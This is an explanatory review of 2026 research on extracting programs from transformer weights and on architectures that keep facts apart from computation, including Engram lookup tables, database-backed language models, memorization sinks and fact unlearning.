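An ordinary transformer is harder to translate because each layer adds its output to the same vector, so features can overlap. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the architecture. In its Discrete Transformer, every part appends its result to a growing list of numbers. Each attention head has to fetch a number from one position, and each small feed-forward unit normally combines two numbers. Early in training, the choices of which position and which numbers to use are weighted mixtures of the options, so gradient descent can adjust them. The weights gradually concentrate until each choice selects a single option.

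To extract a program, the researchers check whether each head always looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. They then search for a formula that reproduces each feed-forward unit. One network had to say whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

u = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

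output = −0.56u + 0.17x + 0.17p

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01. The researchers rounded the coefficients for printing, so the real program is more accurate. The exact rule is x + p − 2xp, which gives 1 for different bits and 0 for equal ones. The raw code keeps the network's own coefficients and its redundant parts, such as two heads that both fetch p. The simplified formula replaces them with the intended rule, though the code and the formula hardly differ in this case.

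They differ more when the raw program is wrong. The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, one fewer than MIPS on the same set. The program for binary addition was right 99% of the time, the one for division by 3 was right 67% of the time, and the one for motion in a magnetic field was right 2% of the time. Rewriting the magnetic field program as the known physical law would give correct answers, but the new program would no longer describe what training had produced. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS does not cover.

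The architecture also affects which algorithm training finds. To predict a mass on a spring, the network usually learned

y_t = y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + x_t

where y_t is the position at step t and x_t is the input. When the researchers hid the last two positions from it, the network learned

y_t = −y_(t−3) + x_t + x_(t−1)

Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so both make the same predictions. Researchers who only want a correct program can use whichever is more convenient, but this extraction gives little evidence about how an ordinary transformer would do the task. Zhang and colleagues also note that tasks that combine information from many positions may require more layers as inputs get longer.

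### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from small transformers with a standard design and standard training. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. Their version has four main instructions:

- `select` compares positions and gives each pair a score.
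- `aggregate` uses such scores to average a variable over the positions so far, as attention does.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like a feed-forward layer.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token.

Every program starts with two variables, which record the token at each position and the position itself.

Huang and colleagues proved that they can translate a GPT-2-style transformer exactly into such a program, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector.

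The exact translation is very long because each route that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable. A layer with four heads turns the two starting variables into 11, adding two for each head and one for the feed-forward layer. Every head in the next layer then works on all 11. When the task was to find the most frequent character in a text, a one-layer network became a 56-line program, while a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which is no easier to read than the weights.

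The researchers therefore remove every part of the program that has little effect on the output, much as in circuit pruning. They also replace the remaining grids of numbers, where they can, with simple named operations, such as a test for whether two tokens are equal. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which calculate each character's share of the text and choose the character with the largest share.

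A shortened program is no longer an exact copy of the network. Huang and colleagues count it as a success if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, and an input matches only if every prediction in it is the same. They compare the program with the network's answers rather than the correct ones, so a successful program has to keep most of the network's mistakes, if there are any.

One network learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The extracted program is

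```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers among the tokens so far. After a start marker and "(()", these are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The second line compares them. There is only one start marker, so its share is 1 divided by the number of tokens. In this example, the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is open. The function allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the start marker's share, and allows the string to end if the difference is zero.

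This comparison works at any length, within the precision of the calculation. Gao and colleagues studied a sparse model of Python code that also averaged brackets, but it did not correct for length and failed on long lists.

The program is only four lines long, but it is not fully transparent because its second line still contains a learned function. The researchers worked out what that function does from its outputs on sample inputs. Networks trained on brackets nested up to 2 or 12 deep gave opening and closing brackets different weights in the average, and their programs needed more complicated rules to compensate. The method kept the unequal weights and the extra rules instead of replacing them with the neater version.

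### Length generalization and memorization

Huang and colleagues expected the method to work on networks that handle inputs longer than any they saw in training, because earlier theory had linked this ability to short RASP programs. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150:

| Tasks | Network handles longer inputs | Decompiled | Network fails on longer inputs | Decompiled |
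|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

An automatic method recovered a program for copying a string without repeated tokens. The program was an induction head, a mechanism researchers had found by hand years earlier. But for strings in which each pair of neighboring tokens occurs only once, two networks led to two different programs.

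Huang and colleagues suggest that the method failed on the other networks because they use "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms", not because the method is flawed. The experiment doesn't establish how these networks work, so the failures aren't enough to show that they memorized their training data. The networks might use lookup tables, several partial rules, or a general rule that breaks down at positions where training did not adjust the weights properly.

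Success is also less likely for such networks because Huang and colleagues extracted and tested programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which these networks fail. To pass, a short program would have to reproduce their errors, which may be irregular. A network could therefore follow a simple rule up to length 50 and still fail this test. The method also failed on five of the formal languages even though the networks handled longer inputs, so a failure does not imply memorization. In some cases the method may fail for technical reasons, such as layer normalization that no linear operation can replace.

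The successes are more informative because they show that a method can sometimes recover a short general procedure from the weights of an ordinarily trained network, without the training examples. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

### Programs in place of attention heads

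Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced individual parts of language models with programs. They recorded where each attention head in four models attended as it read simple stories. They then showed a summary to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for a Python function that predicts the same attention shares from the text alone. To score a function, they compared its shares with the real ones:

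similarity = (sum of the smaller shares) / (sum of the larger shares)

Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, while the program gives all of its attention to the first. The similarity is the sum of the smaller shares for each word (0.7 + 0) divided by the sum of the larger shares (1 + 0.3), or about 54%.

The researchers produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150. They then matched each head with the most similar program written for any head in its model. In GPT-2, that program had been written for a different head 96% of the time, so many of the programs describe common patterns. The average similarity for these matches was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

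Next, they replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the choice of program mattered.

Switching the heads off is a harder baseline for the programs to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, switching heads off always did more damage than replacing them with programs, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been switched off or replaced. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend almost entirely to the first token, and a model may hardly need them. A program that replaces such a head without harm may therefore not have captured anything useful.

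The programs replace only the part of each head that determines where it attends. The original weights still determine what the head copies from there and how that affects the output. For example, a program that finds the previous noun contains no facts about nouns, but the head's remaining weights might.

What counts as an error is also less clear here, because nobody specified what a head should do. The programs smooth over a head's irregularities, but there is no known correct rule to check them against. Some also add patterns that the head does not have. The programs' effect on perplexity shows how much these differences change the model's performance on familiar text, but not whether a program would match the head on unfamiliar text.

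### Reading weights as text

Hayes and colleagues gave a language model examples of another model's activations. Giving the language model the weights and asking what they do would be more direct. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, an MIT laboratory introduced the term "weight-space programming" on November 2, 2026, for reading and writing weights in this way. Ahmed tested the reading part within days.

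Claude Opus 5.5, the model that mislabeled the classes of photographs after Ahmed shuffled their order, did some calculations well. One network stored a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step. The model saw values near 0.729, which is 0.9³, and correctly inferred that the network had trained for about three steps. But it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that classified animal photographs. It correctly linked a feature for dark green to the fourth output, counting from zero, but labeled that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

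This description was of a different task, so it neither kept the network's errors nor replaced them with the intended rule. The model also reported that it had examined the first and last layers closely and only sampled those between. Ahmed did not ask it to calculate the network's output for a given input, which would have been a more direct test of whether it could follow the weights.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to do that calculation for transformers with about 2,000 weights. When the model had to work through a feed-forward layer in a single step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the layer's weights. The researchers then had it multiply by one matrix at a time, while ordinary code did the other operations and passed on the results. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. The model had learned to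 run a network from its weights, reproducing any mistakes the network makes, but it did not produce a shorter description of what the network does.

A model can also write its own code to analyze the weights, as GPT-6 Astra did in the tests by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani. Many of its successful solutions used mathematics that a person can check step by step. Some of its failures came from treating a nonlinear network as linear, or from assuming that networks with similar weights behave alike.

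Weights are much easier to read when they began as a program. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) had language models write the weights of networks that play new games with known rules, and calls these networks "programs in network form". In 21 networks that another group released for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. But a single step of ordinary training destroyed most of one game-playing network's performance.

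## Networks built to keep facts apart from computation

The methods described so far start with a trained network whose facts and procedures are already mixed. Designers can instead reserve a table, a database or a set of neurons for facts before training begins.

### The cognitive core

Karpathy argued for such a separation in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that training on internet text does two unrelated things, giving the network knowledge and developing the algorithms that let it solve problems. His cognitive core would contain only the algorithms and a little of the knowledge.

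AI agents do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet, and Karpathy suspects they might do better with less memorized text to rely on. People's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice. He guesses that a core of about a billion weights could hold a productive conversation and detect when it needed to look something up. It would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that looked up everything could hardly think.

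The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He accepts that carrying less information saves computation, but not that knowledge is a hindrance. He wrote that a version of himself that was equally smart but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". He expects the cognitive core hypothesis to fail because thinking depends on knowledge and varied context.

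Karpathy believes that facts compete with reasoning for the same weights, and Mowshowitz believes that facts supply the material for reasoning. Neither offered an experiment, but both could be right. A network that stores its facts somewhere else could free those weights for reasoning and still have the facts to reason with.

The Neural Turing Machine (2014) gave a network a separate memory, a grid of numbers that it could read and write as it ran. Neural Stored-Program Memory (2019) added a store of weights, from which the network could choose a program at each step. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe two later designs for language models: kNN-LM adjusts its predictions using similar examples from a datastore, and RETRO reads retrieved passages through attention. They point out that most systems of this kind add outside knowledge but leave the knowledge in the weights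 largely intact.

### A lookup table inside a transformer

In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, published Engram, which gives a transformer the lookup step that the standard design lacks. It retrieves a stored vector using only the last few tokens. If each word is one token, this is what happens after "Princess of Wales":

1. Engram merges variants of a token, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
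2. It takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales".
3. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each sequence into a row number.
4. Engram fetches those rows and joins them into one long vector, e.

Engram needs the hash because there are about a quadrillion possible three-token sequences, far too many to give each its own row. Some sequences therefore share a row. To reduce the resulting confusion, Engram uses eight tables, each with its own hash, for each sequence length.

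A second table can distinguish token pairs that share a row in the first. Suppose the first table has seven rows, and its hash doubles the first token's number, adds the second token's number and takes the remainder after dividing by 7. The pairs (3, 5) and (1, 2) both get row 4. The second table has five rows, and its hash adds the first number to three times the second and takes the remainder after dividing by 5. There the pairs get rows 3 and 2, so their combined vectors differ.

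A retrieved vector can still be wrong for the context, either because of a shared row or because the same words have several meanings. A gate therefore controls how much of it the network uses. Two trained matrices turn e into a key k and a value v, and the gate compares the key with the network's current vector h:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−h·k / √d))

Here d is the number of entries in h. Engram rescales h and k to a standard size before computing h·k, and the network then adds roughly α·v to h. The gate lets through 95% of the value when h·k / √d is 3 and 5% when it is −3. The attention layers have already added information from earlier words to h, so the gate can respond to context that the lookup doesn't use.

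In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But the model computes eight gates for each token, and they chose the ones that best matched such patterns.

### What the table adds and what it holds

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward networks (experts) in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. They made room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion weights by cutting the number of experts from 72 to 55. Both models had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them per token and were trained on the same text.

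| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (facts about less familiar subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but that is the figure for a revised version, MMLU-Redux.)

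The two tests of plain factual recall improved least, which suggests that the table's main benefit isn't extra room for facts. Cheng and colleagues think the table mostly saves work in the early layers. They cite a case where an ordinary model needed six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its first layers represented Wales the country, later ones the title, and only the sixth Diana herself. In the Engram model, the activations at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

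This supports Karpathy's view that recalling facts takes resources away from other computation. But nobody removed any knowledge from the Engram model, so its better reasoning is not evidence that a model benefits from knowing less. With the total size fixed, the model did best when the table got 20–25% of the weights that are idle for any given token. When the table's share was too large, the model had too few experts left for reasoning that depends on context.

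To see what the table contributes, the researchers switched off its output in the finished model. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The curvature edit produced a similar but smaller gap between closed-book and open-book questions. Here, the designers also knew in advance which part to switch off.

They caution that the model never ran without its table during training, so some of the drop may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar activations rather than from missing facts. They therefore emphasize the two extremes over the tasks that mix several abilities.

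The main network also kept some facts. Without the table, the model retained 29% of its TriviaQA score and could still answer about 15% of the questions. The table holds ordinary phrases such as "By the way" as well as facts, which may be one reason reading comprehension also declined.

Engram has no entry for a country's capital that someone could correct. The row numbers depend on the exact words, so "capital of Myanmar" and "Myanmar's capital" lead to different rows. Each row is a vector produced by training, and it affects the output only through matrices that all the rows share. An engineer can find every row but does not know what it means, and Feldman and colleagues note that people cannot directly inspect or edit memories of this kind.

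The table can at least be physically separated from the rest of the network. The rows the model looks up depend only on the tokens, so a computer can keep the table in cheaper memory and fetch those rows ahead of time. Storing a table of 100 billion weights this way slowed a model by at most 2.8%.

Similar lookups have since appeared in other models, and *NGM* (2026) lists LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among them. *FactorEngram* (2026) builds its entries from a shared set of components and reports better overall results than Engram in models with up to 1 billion weights. However, sharing components makes the memory harder to edit, because changing one alters every entry that uses it.

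### Facts in a readable database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts into a database that people can read. Their design is now known as a limited memory language model. Each entry has a form such as

(Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio

GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers used these to train a smaller model that marked the rest of their Wikipedia text. This produced 54.6 million entries. They then inserted database queries and the returned values into the text and trained a network on it with a modified loss:

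L = −(sum of log p over all tokens except the returned values)

A token left out of the loss produces no error signal, so training does not push the weights toward producing "Ajaccio" at that point. The network learns to write the query and continue from the answer. When someone uses the model, a separate program runs each query and inserts the value from the closest matching entry.

Some knowledge can still get into the weights. The marking model may miss a fact, and returned values are still part of the input when the network learns to predict later words. To measure how much knowledge the weights held, Zhao and colleagues switched off the database for a model with 382 million weights. The share of correct statements in the model's biographies fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

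On a test of completing factual statements, the model scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it. Some answers are guessable. For example, one statement says that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian ____, and the missing word is "actor". A model might get this right from the usual wording of biographies, without any stored facts about Sahni.

Deleting a fact is as simple as in the program for capitals: remove its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 200 invented authors by removing the entries for some of them. The model's answers about those authors became statistically indistinguishable from the answers of a model that had never trained on them, and its other abilities did not suffer.

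This database can hold only facts in the form of a subject, a relation and a value. In the 2026 successor, Feldman and colleagues let the network retrieve any short piece of text. When the network produces a special marker, its activation at that point serves as the query. A search program finds the most similar key in an index and inserts the text stored with it. The index has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with web pages included.

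To train these queries, the researchers paired each marked fact with a question, such as "Where was Napoleon born?" If f is the query vector and q is the vector for the right question, training increases

exp(f·q / τ) / [sum of exp(f·qₖ / τ) over all questions in the batch]

where τ controls how strongly the closest match dominates. The fraction is large when f is similar to the right question and different from all the others. People can still read and delete the stored text, but the query itself is no longer readable.

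Feldman and colleagues also tested the model with retrieval disabled. These are the results for a version with 360 million weights that trained on web text:

| Test | Ordinary model | With the index | Index disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
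| Accuracy of biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

They conclude from the large drops that the knowledge has moved out of the weights. But these drops, the differences between the last two columns, mainly measure how useful the index is. Comparing the model without its index to the ordinary model is a better way to judge how much less the weights contain. By that comparison, the weights held about half as much of the knowledge that TriviaQA tests as the ordinary model's did, but nearly as much of what PopQA tests, and the biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's. The separation is therefore real, but it varies across the tests. Preventing the model from producing the marker also put it in a situation it had not met in training, as happened with Engram.

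The main network can still process language, and both groups report that their models score about the same as ordinary models on general tests of language understanding. The network also has to keep the common knowledge needed to form a query. To look up Napoleon's birthplace, it must encode the fact that people have birthplaces and detect that the sentence needs one.

The successor model was weak at deciding when to look something up. Forcing it to make a lookup before it answered raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and a smaller number came from not retrieving anything. *Evolve* (2026) describes another system with an outside knowledge store, which avoids the problem by giving its small model reference text for every factual question. The paper argues that small models are poor at judging what they know, an ability Karpathy's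 cognitive core would need.

### Neurons reserved for memorized text

A third approach keeps memorized text in the weights but gathers it in known places. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, began by showing why this text is hard to remove from an ordinary network. They trained networks on children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. For some networks, they also attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. Existing methods for finding and deleting the neurons responsible for memorization removed the random strings more effectively than the stories, and with less damage to the model's general ability. A repeated story has much in common with other stories, so the network can memorize it partly with features it already uses for ordinary language.

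Strict separation during training did not work either. When repeated text updated only one set of neurons and all other text updated only the rest, the network learned general language more slowly. Deleting the first set then made the network worse still, because the remaining neurons had adapted to that set's output.

Their solution was to let most neurons learn from all the training data. In their small experiments, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were always active, and the rest formed a pool of memorization sinks. Each story's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was active, so the same neurons were active every time the network trained on that story.

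Training on any other story can disturb what the shared neurons have memorized, but each sink neuron is active for only some of those stories, so it retains more. Once the sinks help the network predict a story well, the error signal becomes small, and training does little to make the shared neurons memorize that story. Patterns that occur in many stories are reinforced by each of them, so they can accumulate in the shared neurons.

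The method partly worked. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The rest of the memorization apparently remained in the shared neurons. The models performed about as well on new stories as they did with ordinary training. The method relies on recognizing repeated text. It still worked when 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but was much less effective when half were wrong.

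In a 2026 successor, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles has its own set of sinks. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, and each article uses 100 of the sinks. Two random sets of this size overlap by only 1.25 neurons on average, so one pool can serve millions of articles.

To remove an article, the researchers replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. The results closely matched those of a model trained from scratch without the article. Even that model correctly predicted some facts found only in the missing article, presumably by inference from related text.

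They also removed the Harry Potter books from another model. When trained further on parts of the books, it regained the knowledge no faster than a model that had never seen them. A standard method had suppressed the books in an ordinary model, but it failed this test within ten training steps.

This design separates facts by how widely they occur, much as the curvature edit did. Many articles mention that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so that fact belongs in the shared neurons, along with grammar and any general operation. The model would also be a poor cognitive core because a person or another program has to identify the relevant article and switch on the right sink neurons.

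### Unlearning facts to leave a logic core

In *Digital Metabolism* (January 2026), Peng, Fang and Sun tried to reach a cognitive core more directly, by making an existing model forget facts. They reported that it forgot them and that its reasoning changed as a result. They worked with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and 15 city-country pairs.

The researchers penalized the model for naming the right country on its own and rewarded it for doing so when the prompt contained the answer. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the fact from the activations at layer 20, and changed the model's weights to make the probe fail. Another term in the training loss kept the model's predictions close to its original ones.

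Afterwards, the model named none of the countries without help, but all of them when the prompt supplied the answer. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 options. These results are good evidence that the model had stopped recalling these facts in the usual way. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the facts could still be in other layers or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

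The evidence about reasoning is much weaker. Peng and colleagues show the model's answers to two problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and give no overall score. The new model divided its answers into numbered steps, and they interpret this as a sign that forgetting had freed capacity for logic. But the original model also worked through both problems and got them right. They concede that the new format could be a side effect of the training term that kept the new model's predictions close to the original model's.

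Their explanation is also unlikely because the facts take up so little of the model's capacity. Picking one country out of about 200 takes less than 8 bits, so the 15 facts contain at most 120 bits. The model could hold about a billion bits at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Even the curvature edit, which removed far more memorized material from a larger model, did not clearly improve its reasoning.
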